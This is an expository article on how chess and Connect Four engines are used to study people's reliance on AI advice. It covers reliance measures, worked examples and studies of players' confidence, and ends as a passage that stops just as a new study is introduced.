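# Games and board-game engines as testbeds for human reliance on AI advice

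## How reliance on an adviser is measured in a game

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which people act on what a computer system recommends. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone may distrust a bank's adviser but follow the advice because nothing better is available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. Reliance matters because most advisory systems are good but imperfect, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation also accepts the system's mistakes, while one who accepts none gets no benefit from it.

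Researchers study reliance on AI advice in games, among other settings. In a typical experiment, a player looks at a position, a program recommends a move, and the player decides how to respond. Experimenters have used Connect Four, chess, card games and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation. Many of the tools come from chess, including programs that can recommend moves and numerical measures of how good a player or a move is.

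### Engines, scores and ratings

An engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves in a board game. A traditional chess engine searches through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function scores the positions at the end of each line, and the engine picks the move that gives the best score against good replies. Scores are usually given in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage equivalent to one extra pawn.

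Two engines recur in this research, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes both as they were in 2020. Stockfish, a free program that runs all the computer analysis on the chess site Lichess, evaluated pieces and their placement using rules that human experts had written. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of DeepMind's AlphaZero, instead used a neural network trained on games that the program played against itself.

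Centipawns are an awkward unit for judging decisions because losing a pawn may decide a level game but barely matters to a player who is a queen ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore converted Stockfish's scores into chances of winning, using a table of how often Lichess players had won from positions with a given score. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the mover's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Such a conversion lets an experimenter measure the harm from bad advice and the gain from good advice on the same scale.

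An Elo rating estimates a player's strength, rather than the quality of a single move, from results against rated opponents. In the standard formula, a player who leads by d rating points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 200 points therefore corresponds to about 76%, and a lead of 400 to about 91%. Ratings change after every game, and beating a much stronger opponent raises a player's rating more than beating a weak one.

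Lichess uses a descendant of Elo's system called Glicko-2. In 2020 the average rating on the site was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A rating means something only within the pool of players that produced it. Versions of Leela, for example, are rated on an internal scale, and a 2700 on that scale can't be compared with a 2700 on Lichess. Likewise, a claim that an adviser is a certain number of points stronger than the person it advises is meaningful only if both ratings come from the same pool.

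### Advisers of chosen strength

Experimenters need an adviser that is right often enough to be worth listening to but still makes enough mistakes to test whether people accept wrong advice. An adviser that never errs is of limited use in this research because it doesn't allow that test.

The traditional way to weaken an engine is to limit how far ahead it searches, as Lichess does to create eight levels of computer opponent. With an engine such as Leela, researchers can instead save copies of the network during training, as it progresses from near-random moves to world-class play, and use an early copy. Either method produces engines of graded strength. Chess players had the impression that weakened engines did not play like weak humans, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg knew of no quantitative evidence either way.

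The test checked whether an engine chose the same move as the human player in positions from Lichess games. It used 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, all between players of similar rating. It excluded the first ten half-moves of every game, where players often follow memorised openings, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. Roughly 500,000 positions remained in each band.

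Fifteen versions of Stockfish, with depth limits from 1 to 15, matched the human move 33 to 41% of the time. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, so the shallow searches did not imitate weak players. The strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players, but the match rate did not rise steadily with depth, and depth 1 matched more human moves than depth 5. Leela reached 46% at its strongest, but each version did about equally well on weak and strong players.

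So a depth-limited engine does not play like a weaker human. It can have a human's results without making a human's moves.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained networks of the AlphaZero type on human games to predict the move a human played rather than the move that would win. They called the result Maia. It has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from a single rating band. Maia takes the current position and the last six moves by each side, and outputs the move it calculates to be most likely. It does no search, and adding a small one made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy ranged from 46% to nearly 53%, and each version did best on players rated close to its training band. This was a clear improvement, but even the best version missed almost half of the human moves. The versions for 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions, despite the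 800 points between them.

In research on reliance, the way an engine is weakened affects the kind of mistakes in its advice as well as their number. A player advised by a shallow-searching engine has to catch mistakes unlike those of human opponents. Maia's advice contains mistakes that people of a known level tend to make, and the player may well make the same ones, in which case the advice will confirm the error. An experimenter who compares advisers of different strengths, as in a Connect Four study with three, may therefore be varying the kind of error along with the rate.

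### The propose-then-revise design

When a player sees an engine's recommendation and then plays that move, the final move alone doesn't show whether the player followed the advice or had intended the move all along.

In the propose-then-revise design, the player commits to a move, sees the advice, then makes a final move, which may be the same as the first. Psychologists developed this sequence, which they call the judge-advisor system, to study how people use advice from other people. It is now also standard in studies of AI advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In 20 of them, participants made a first decision before seeing the advice.

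In a recent study outside games, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants made predictions about strangers, such as whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and stated their confidence. They then saw the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers and decided again. Tsuchiya and Baba chose small statistical models as advisers because each was right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases.

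When the player's decisions before and after seeing the advice are both recorded, the simplest measure of reliance is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the player changes to the adviser's move. Judging whether that reliance was wise also requires knowing which moves were right. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

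Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned these ideas into a pair of rates, which about half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review now use:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

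Under-reliance is the shortfall from 100% in relative AI reliance, and over-reliance is the shortfall from 100% in relative self-reliance. Either rate can mislead on its own, because a person who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while a person who accepts none scores the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%, so they mostly kept their first answers, whether right or wrong. Participants who also saw which words had driven the adviser's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and about the same relative self-reliance.

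Neither rate includes cases in which the person and the adviser agree from the start. If the person's final decision is also the same, an observer cannot tell whether they relied on the advice or on their own judgement.

A chess position usually offers dozens of legal moves, so a player and an engine can disagree and both be wrong, which is impossible when the only answers are "genuine" and "fake". The player's final choice can also be a move that neither of them had proposed. The two rates leave out positions in which both are wrong, though these still count towards the switch rate.

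### A worked example

In an invented experiment with 100 positions, the player and the adviser choose the same move in 60 and different moves in 40. The player keeps every move on which they agree, and when they disagree, plays either the original move or the adviser's.

| First move and advice | Positions | Switches | Right final moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same move, right | 50 | none | 50 |
| Same move, wrong | 10 | none | 0 |
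| Different moves, only the adviser right | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Different moves, only the player right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Different moves, neither right | 6 | not specified | 0 |
| Total | 100 | at least 16 | 68 |

The player switches in 12 of the 24 positions where switching helps, so relative AI reliance is 50%. The player doesn't switch in 6 of the 10 where switching hurts, so relative self-reliance is 60%. The switch rate is between 40 and 55%, depending on how often the player switches in the six positions where neither move is right.

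The player alone would score 60, from the 50 right moves shared with the adviser and 10 that only the player found. The adviser alone would score 74. Together they score 68, because the advice corrected 12 of the player's wrong moves and led the player to abandon 4 right ones. A player who always recognized the right move when either side proposed it would score 84, since neither side found a right move in the other 16 positions.

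The advice helped, but the player would have done better by copying the adviser every time. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, which maps 84 chess studies published since 2023, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that an improvement with a machine's help does not show that the person and machine together play better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate only when the pair meets this stricter standard. The invented player could meet it without getting better at rejecting wrong advice, but would need to accept right advice in at least 19 of the 24 positions instead of 12.

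The example also shows that leaving out the first move can make a player look more credulous than they are. The player ended up making the wrong move the adviser recommended in at least 14 of the 26 positions where the adviser was wrong (54%), and played something else in only 12 of the 74 positions where the adviser was right (16%). But 10 of those 14 wrong moves were the player's own first choice, and the player turned down half of the advice that would have helped. Raees and Papangelis call measuring reliance from only the advice and the final answer the traditional view, and ten of their 22 experiments used it.

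### Relying at the wrong rate, and at the wrong moments

One weakness of counting over-reliance and under-reliance is that every acceptance of wrong advice is treated as a fault, even when accepting it was sensible. A weak player who follows a strong engine will sometimes make a mistake as a result, but following the engine may still be a sound policy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two difficulties. One is knowing how often the adviser does better than oneself. The other is recognising the particular cases in which it does. Their framework separates the losses from each by comparing the real player with an imaginary rational one, who knows the statistics of the task and makes full use of everything on view. Both choose between the player's first move and the adviser's.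 The comparison uses four scores:

- The **baseline** is the best score available from always following the same source. In the example it is the adviser's 74.
- The **benchmark** is what the rational player scores by choosing case by case, 84 if the right choice is always recognisable.
- The **observed score** is what the real player achieved, 68.
- The **constrained benchmark** is what the rational player would score if obliged to switch exactly as often as the real player did, but free to choose when.

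The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, or the score lost by switching too often or too seldom overall. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the observed score, or the score lost by switching in the wrong places. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, 10 points in the example, to compare experiments with different scoring.

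How the 16 lost points divide between reliance loss and discrimination loss depends on how often the player switched in the six positions with no right move. Switches there don't change the score, but they count towards how often the player switches. If the player never switched in those six, the total is 16 switches. A rational player who switched 16 times would do so only where the adviser alone was right, and would score 50 + 16 + 10 = 76. The reliance loss and the discrimination loss are then 8 points each. If the player switched in all six, the total is 22 switches. The rational player would then score 82, so the reliance loss falls to 2 points and the discrimination loss rises to 14.

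Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the final score are the same in both versions, but the remedies differ. In the first version, the player would avoid half of the loss by accepting advice more often and choosing well when to make the extra switches. Telling the player how accurate the adviser is might achieve some of that improvement. In the second version, the player already switches nearly often enough but needs help recognizing which recommendations are good.

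The figure of 84 overstates what a rational player could achieve, and Guo and colleagues treat this kind of benchmark as an upper bound. If nearly every case is unique, as most middle-game chess positions are, the data contain no repeats that would show how often the adviser is right in such a case, so the calculation in effect gives the rational player the answers. For a lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and let the rational player learn from the groups.

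Guo and colleagues applied this separation to three earlier experiments. In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the adviser was so much better than the participants that the benchmark lay barely above the baseline. Participants had almost nothing to add, so no way of presenting the advice could have made the pair much better than the adviser. A full-strength chess engine advising an amateur would create the same problem, which is one reason to weaken it. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, on questions from the American law school admission test, participants accepted advice more often than they should have, and the original researchers suspected that this was why explanations had not helped. Guo and colleagues found that the over-reliance reduced performance very little and that most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

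The remaining case concerns the propose-then-revise design itself. In 2021, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the recommendation from the start, and others saw it only after making their own judgement. Deciding first brought the overall rate of reliance closer to the ideal but made discrimination slightly worse. Asking players for a first move can therefore change how they rely on advice, so a switch rate from such an experiment need not hold for a player who sees the engine's choice at once.

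In games, the framework allows only a choice between two moves, so it can't account for a third move that the player finds on reflection. It also doesn't show whether discrimination fails because the player misjudges the engine's reliability in a position or their own. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention aimed at one of the losses will probably affect the other.

### The case for games, and the objection

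McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because programs play it better than any human, because websites record each position, move and thinking time, and because ratings place everyone from beginner to world champion on one scale. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted to model human play, but each of these properties is also useful for studying advice. An experimenter can use an adviser of any human skill level and knows the player's level on the same scale. To calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the experimenter has to judge the player's first move, the advice and the final move. An engine can judge all three in seconds, for as many positions as the player is willing to complete. Researchers have made little use of this so far. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that human–AI collaboration was among the less explored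 parts of the chess literature.

Establishing whether advice is correct can take more work outside games. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Three car experts had to determine the right answer for each listing. The researchers then fixed the model's accuracy at 75% by choosing three listings it had judged correctly for each one it had judged incorrectly.

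In the study by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so about two thirds of the overrides rejected correct advice. If participants had overridden at random, that share would have been about three quarters, because the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, which suggests they had some ability, though not much, to tell them apart. Their final answers were right in about 64% of trials, well below the adviser's 75%. The study showed the advice at once, without first recording participants' own decisions, so the figures can't be used to separate people whom the advice persuaded from people who already agreed with it.

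One objection to using games is that an engine can supply the right chess move and a mistake has no serious consequences. Raees and Papangelis raise related doubts about reliance research as a whole. Existing measures come mostly from tasks with fixed right answers, whereas the output of generative AI often has none, and 20 of their 22 experiments used people with no expertise in the task. They also cite evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth much more to them than the effort of checking.

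Measuring over-reliance requires a known right answer in any setting, not only in games. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, so researchers must know which advice was wrong, and the hotel-review and used-car experiments had to fix an answer too. Games compare well with the usual alternatives on expertise, since club players have years of practice and a rating that reflects it, unlike crowd workers judging hotel reviews. Stakes are a harder problem. Prize money and rating points give players a reason to care, but they are a poor substitute for the stakes of a medical diagnosis. It seems safer to assume that the direction of an effect carries over, such as whether people accept more advice when they doubt themselves, than to expect the same switch rate in a hospital as in chess.

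The right move in chess can depend on the player's skill. An engine's best move may be best only if the player finds the precise follow-up three moves later, and a player who cannot find it might have been safer with the second-best move. A test made of separate positions counts the engine's move as right either way. Experiments over full games can reveal the harm, because the player has to continue from the position that the advice produced.

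## Connect Four with advisers of three strengths

In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents’ Advice?*, Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024) studied AI advice over full games of Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping a disc into one of seven columns, where it falls to the lowest free space. A player wins by getting four of their own discs in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and the game is a draw if all 42 spaces fill up first.

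Participants played ten games in a propose-then-revise design, advised by a neural network with a low, medium or high amount of training. The advice appeared either as a single recommended move or as probabilities over the possible moves.

Participants with the highly trained adviser improved, but their performance soon levelled off as they relied on it uncritically. Participants with the less trained advisers relied on them too little. The display format had no effect on participants' skill or choices.

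### A game with exact answers

Connect Four is a solved game, meaning researchers know how any position will end if both sides play perfectly. J. D. Allen and Victor Allis each solved it in 1988, publishing within 15 days of each other. The first player can always win by starting in the centre column. Any other first move lets the second player force at least a draw, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

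A computer can now look up the result of any Connect Four position instead of working it out, using the table Böck (2025) produced in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*. The table took 47 hours to compute on one processor core and fills 89.6 gigabytes. With perfect play on both sides, the first player wins with the 41st disc, leaving one space empty.

A solved game lets an experimenter score moves exactly, whereas a chess engine can only estimate the value of most positions. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, judged game-playing networks by their regret, the value of the best available move minus the value of the move chosen. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a move that turns a winning position into a drawn one has a regret of 1, and one that turns it into a lost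 position has a regret of 2.

When the player and the adviser choose different columns, exact scores show whether one move was right, both were right or neither was. If both moves keep a forced win, switching between them neither helps nor hurts the player.

Exact scores have limits too. In a lost position every move leads to defeat, so even a move that loses at once has a regret of zero. Böck's program and the solver that Boige and colleagues used avoid this by also counting the moves left to the end, which ranks a slow loss above a quick one. The scores also assume a perfect opponent. Against a person, a move that sets a trap may win more often than the theoretically correct one.

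### Three amounts of training and two displays

The three amounts of training and two displays make six conditions. The design was between-subjects, so each participant experienced only one condition. Experience with the strong adviser therefore could not affect what participants expected of the weak one, but differences in ability between participants add noise to every comparison.

Varying an adviser's training is a convenient way to vary its strength, though equal increases in training don't bring equal increases in strength. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-type networks with different sizes and computing budgets, and calculated Elo ratings for 1,326 Connect Four agents. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that ratings in such experiments rise with the logarithm of the computing used in training,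 so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of points. Labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" training therefore put advisers in order without showing how far apart they are in playing strength, or how any of them compares with the person receiving the advice.

The probabilistic display contains more information than the single move, but its percentages are easy to misread. An AlphaZero-type network estimates the game's outcome and, separately, gives each move a probability. Boige and colleagues describe how it learns the move probabilities by matching how often a search through possible continuations tried each move. If a display uses these probabilities, 80% on a column doesn't mean an 80% chance of winning. The network could give 50% each to two moves that both win, or 95% to one move in a position that is already lost.

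### Too little reliance on the weaker advisers

A weaker adviser can be worth following. A lightly trained network may make many mistakes but still choose better moves than a beginner, who then plays worse by rejecting most of its advice.

The under-reliance may occur because bad advice in Connect Four is easier to recognise than good advice. If the adviser fails to block three in a row, the player can see the mistake immediately. A good move in the middle of the game may help only many turns later, and the player may never connect it with the win. Someone who judges the adviser by its visible mistakes will underestimate it.

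Recent work with chatbots supports part of this explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people reasoning questions, then had them discuss five of their answers with a language model before answering again. They told the model which answer to argue for, so that in the first four discussions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

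When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, a consistently helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not learn to prefer the helpful model. Reliance generally started high and fell when participants saw evidence of mistakes, rather than growing as the model gave good advice. If Connect Four players behave similarly, a few obvious early errors could make them rely less on a weak adviser in the remaining games.

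*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that people can also rely too much on a weak adviser. Participants tried to detect lies in transcripts from a game show, and those who relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing its quality did worse than they would have done alone. Their performance recovered once they learned how effective the adviser was. The two studies may have opposite results because a Connect Four player can at least check advice by looking for immediate threats, while a transcript offers few ways to check a verdict.

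The adviser's strength relative to the user also matters. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, strong teams tended to rely too little on the AI and weak teams too much. Overall, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had initially been right. A Connect Four adviser with little training could likewise be a good guide for a beginner but a poor one for an expert.

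### When following every move is the best policy

Following a much stronger adviser on every move can be the best way to win, even though calling this "uncritical" sounds like a criticism. A player should follow the advice whenever its expected regret, given everything the player can see, is lower than that of their own move. Following every time is therefore best if the adviser does better than the player in every kind of position the player can distinguish. Being better on average isn't enough, because the player might be able to recognise positions where their own move is better.

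In an invented example, a player and an adviser disagree in 100 positions. The player feels sure in 40 of them and unsure in 60. If the adviser is strong, it is right in 24 of the sure positions and 48 of the unsure ones, while the player is right in 12 and 6. If the adviser is weak, it is right in 12 and 27, while the player is right in 20 and 15. The table shows how many right moves each policy produces.

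| Policy | Strong adviser | Weak adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 72 | 39 |
| Follow only when unsure | 60 | 47 |
| Never follow | 18 | 35 |

A player who trusts their own judgement when they feel sure loses 12 right moves with the strong adviser and gains 8 with the weak one. Following even the weak adviser every time is better than ignoring it, though it is wrong in most of these disagreements. Counting right moves treats every mistake as equally bad, so in a real game the calculation should use regret instead.

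People often fail to get the benefit of a superior adviser. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. A player who copies every move of a stronger Connect Four adviser avoids that shortfall by playing exactly as well as the adviser.

Players who accept every recommendation can't play better than the adviser, which would explain why performance levelled off.

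Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, even if it raised performance. In their view, people who accept everything an accurate system recommends are merely complying. The distinction is useful, but it is hard to draw from behaviour alone. One player may have compared the adviser's moves with their own and sensibly decided to defer, while another may have stopped looking at the board. Both will accept every move, and their results will be the same until the adviser makes a mistake that the attentive player would have noticed.

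In Connect Four, even a beginner can check whether they have a winning move and whether the opponent threatens to win next turn. Following the network's advice except when it misses one of these takes almost no effort and can only help. This policy is the same as always following the advice if the network never makes such elementary mistakes. But if it makes even a few, always following is not the best policy, however strong the network is otherwise.

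### What copying costs in learning

A player can win games by copying an adviser's moves without learning how to find them. Dunning and colleagues concluded that the advisers' value depended partly on how well users could learn from the advice. That ability matters little for winning if the adviser is always available and always better than the player, but it matters more if the player will later have to play alone or notice when the adviser is wrong.

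The best policy therefore depends on how long the advice will last. For example, a player who copies the adviser might win 8 of 10 assisted games and then 4 of every 10 alone. If the same player instead tried to work out each move and sometimes overruled the adviser, they might win 7 of the assisted games and then 5 of every 10 alone. Copying would gain one win while the advice lasts but lose one in every ten games afterwards, so it would be worse for anyone who will play more than ten games alone.

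There is some evidence that using AI help can worsen people's later performance without it. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of the gap may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

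The propose-then-revise design should in principle show learning during play, since players who are learning will propose better moves before they see the advice. But players who expect to copy the adviser have little reason to think hard about their proposals, so poor proposals could mean either that they have learned nothing or only that they have stopped trying. Having them play without advice is a cleaner test. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) examines unassisted performance in research that included Connect Four with a chatbot coach.

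### What the display result can show

Dunning and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that showing probabilities will by itself make people choose better when to rely on an adviser. It doesn't establish that the two displays are equivalent, which would require a narrow range of plausible effects. If the data were consistent with a difference in win rate of at most 2 percentage points either way, the choice of display would hardly matter, but if they were consistent with a difference of 15 points, the study could have missed an important effect.

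The design is also better at detecting an overall effect of the display than an effect limited to one adviser. With six groups of equal size, the overall comparison between displays uses every participant. A comparison for the weakest adviser alone uses a third of them, so its margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as the overall comparison's. For a test of whether the display's effect differs between two levels of training, the margin is about 2.4 times as wide. The experiment could therefore miss a benefit of showing probabilities to users of a weak adviser.

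It is plausible that showing probabilities affects players' choices only with the weaker advisers. Players who always follow a strong adviser simply pick the move with the highest probability, so they would make the same choice if they saw that move alone. Probabilities can affect the decision only if the player is willing to consider another move, and even then they add little when the network puts nearly all the probability on one move.

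Other experiments suggest that information about an adviser's confidence can change how people rely on the adviser without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, people accepted recommendations more often when the system displayed high rather than low confidence. Their decisions were no better, because the cases in which the system had low confidence were also hard for them. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants accepted more advice when they could see that separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, but they became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

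The same difficulty could arise in Connect Four. A network may split its probability between two columns because the position is complicated, and a beginner is unlikely to know which to choose either. Showing percentages would be more useful in positions that are hard for the network but that the player understands. An experiment with enough of those positions would better test whether probabilities help.

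## How good and bad advice changes players' confidence

Players who get repeated advice form a view of the adviser and may also revise their view of themselves. *Checkmate! The willingness to accept computer aid* (Emmen, 2015), an early chess study, recorded only whether people took the advice. Its 29 participants knew the rules of chess and chose a single move in each of six puzzles.

Two puzzles came with no help. In two others, a suggested move appeared beside the board. In the last two, participants could enter a move or choose "Assistant, solve it for me!", which showed them the computer's move only when it was too late to change it. Each pair had an easy puzzle, with a win in one move, and a hard one, with a win in two. The best scorer would receive 25 euros. Emmen chose computer moves that were plausible but never the best, so anyone who used one failed the puzzle.

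| Help | Difficulty | Used the computer's move | Found the best move | Played something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible suggestion | Easy | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Visible suggestion | Hard | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| "Solve it for me" | Easy | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| "Solve it for me" | Hard | 8 | 6 | 15 |

Participants used the visible suggestion in 59% of cases and the hidden one in 26%. Emmen also wanted to know whether people would look for a better move than the computer's. Few succeeded on the hard puzzle when the suggestion was visible. Participants found the best move in 35 of 58 attempts without help, compared with 13 of 58 with a visible suggestion.

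These figures probably overstate the computer's influence, because Emmen didn't record which move participants had in mind before they saw its suggestion. One participant welcomed a suggestion as "confirmation of my idea". Each kind of help was also tested on a different pair of puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. On the hard puzzles, participants who rated their own chess more highly used the computer less.

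Participants' comments suggest that their opinions of the computer changed during the puzzles. One participant accepted a suggestion because "The computer had a good idea the last time", though it had never offered the best move. Another lost confidence in it after a single poor move. But Emmen asked about trust in computer advice only once, before the puzzles began, so the study could not measure these changes.

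### Confidence recorded after every move

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked players' confidence in the adviser and in themselves over a longer series of chess puzzles. The 100 participants, who knew the rules of chess, solved 3 practice puzzles and 30 test puzzles. In each puzzle, the player to move could force checkmate in four moves.

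Every puzzle followed the propose-then-revise design. After making their final move, participants read whether it was advantageous or disadvantageous. They then answered "How good are you in making good chess moves?" and the same question about the AI. The five possible answers ranged from "very bad", coded as 0, to "very good", coded as 1, in steps of 0.25. Participants also gave both ratings before seeing any advice.

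*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the engine Stockfish supplied the advice and the researchers controlled how often it was good. A good suggestion was the engine's top move, and a bad one was its seventh choice. The researchers made sure that the top move always left the player better off than the opponent and the seventh always left the player worse off. For half of the participants, 80% of suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last 10. The other half had the 20% rate first and the 80% rate afterwards.

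Participants gained 5 points for an advantageous final move and lost 5 for a disadvantageous one. Those who finished with more than 40 points won extra money, which required at least 20 advantageous moves out of 30. Always copying the AI would produce an average of 18 advantageous moves in the first group and 12 in the second, so to win the money, most participants had to notice when the AI's advice was bad and choose better moves themselves.

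Few players could have done this by checking the suggestions on the board. To confirm a forced mate in four, a player has to work through three replies by the opponent, which is hard for someone who only knows the rules. Players could judge the adviser much more easily from the verdict after each puzzle.

Chong and colleagues found that participants' decisions to accept or reject a suggestion depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the group's research, adds that poor suggestions lowered participants' self-confidence. Participants often blamed themselves for failures the AI had caused and then kept relying on it, which Chong and colleagues call a vicious cycle.

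This is the opposite of the self-serving pattern, in which people take credit for success and blame failure on bad luck or on others.

### One run of bad advice

In an invented run that follows the experiment's rules, a player in the first group makes 15 advantageous moves in the first 20 puzzles, for a score of 50. They rate themselves at 0.5 and the AI at 0.75. The AI's advice then becomes mostly wrong, without warning.

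| Puzzle | First move | Suggestion | Final move | Points | Self-confidence | Confidence in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Good | Bad | Suggestion | −5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 22 | Good | Bad | Suggestion | −5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 23 | Bad | Bad | First move | −5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 24 | Bad | Good | Suggestion | +5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 25 | Good | Bad | Suggestion | −5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In puzzle 21, the player finds a good move but switches to the AI's bad one because the AI has usually been right. The player learns that the final move was disadvantageous but not that their first move was good, so they decide they should have spotted the problem, and they lower their rating of themselves.

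The same thing happens in puzzle 22. This time the player loses confidence in the AI too, but they now have so little confidence in their own chess that they still think its advice is more likely to be right.

In puzzle 23, the player keeps their own move instead of taking the AI's suggestion. Both moves are bad, but the verdict makes overruling the AI look like a mistake. The AI then gives its only good suggestion of the run, the player accepts it, and their opinion of the AI recovers. In puzzle 25, the player abandons another good move of their own.

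The player's score falls from 50 to 35, but it would have risen to 55 if they had kept their first moves. They switched all three times that their first move was good and the suggestion was bad, so their relative self-reliance is 0%.

The player is right to accept some of the blame, since they made the final choice each time. But they are wrong to conclude that they are bad at finding moves, because in three of the five puzzles they found a good move and then gave it up for a worse suggestion. The experiment asked participants only how good they were at making good moves, so someone who doubted their judgement of advice, rather than their chess, could not report that separately.

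The feedback makes this confusion hard to correct. A player who always switches to the AI's suggestion never learns whether their own first move was good, so a low opinion of their own chess goes untested. Chong and colleagues recorded whether each first move was advantageous but did not tell participants. An experiment that gave players feedback on both their first and final moves could test whether they rely on bad advice because they lack this information or because they blame themselves too readily.

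### How far self-confidence explains acceptance

The researchers set the AI's accuracy but not participants' self-confidence, so the link between self-confidence and acceptance could partly reflect something else. For example, a difficult position could make a player both less sure of themselves and more willing to take advice. Using only mates in four reduces this problem, though two mates in four can differ in difficulty.

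Surprisingly, confidence in the AI had no influence. A sensible player would weigh it against their confidence in themselves, because self-doubt is a reason to follow an adviser only if the adviser is better. The reason may be that both questions were about general ability. A participant can think the AI plays well overall and still see something wrong with a particular move.

The result also doesn't hold for every task. Carnegie Mellon University describes a companion study in which people designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that support bridges and roofs, with suggestions from an AI. Participants' confidence in the AI and in themselves both affected whether they accepted its suggestions, but in opposite directions. Their confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. Their self-confidence was unaffected by the AI's accuracy at first, then fell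 when that accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) likewise concludes that people's beliefs about themselves and about the AI's reliability both shape their confidence when they use generative AI.

Confidence in one's ability is also different from confidence in a particular answer, since a person can doubt their own ability and still be confident in an answer because it came from a machine. In a September 2026 experiment reported in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with free use of ChatGPT finished more confident in their decisions than those who worked alone. Among students who had AI help, those with greater final confidence tended to have accepted more incorrect advice, with a correlation of 0.29. In the chess result, by contrast, self-doubt led people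 to accept bad suggestions. The two findings may be compatible because the students rated their confidence after they had used the advice, so accepting a convincing wrong answer may have made them feel sure.

### Two advisers and one late score

The chess players had one adviser and got feedback after every move. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (March 2026), Parakh and Feigh gave players two advisers and showed them a score only at the end of each game.

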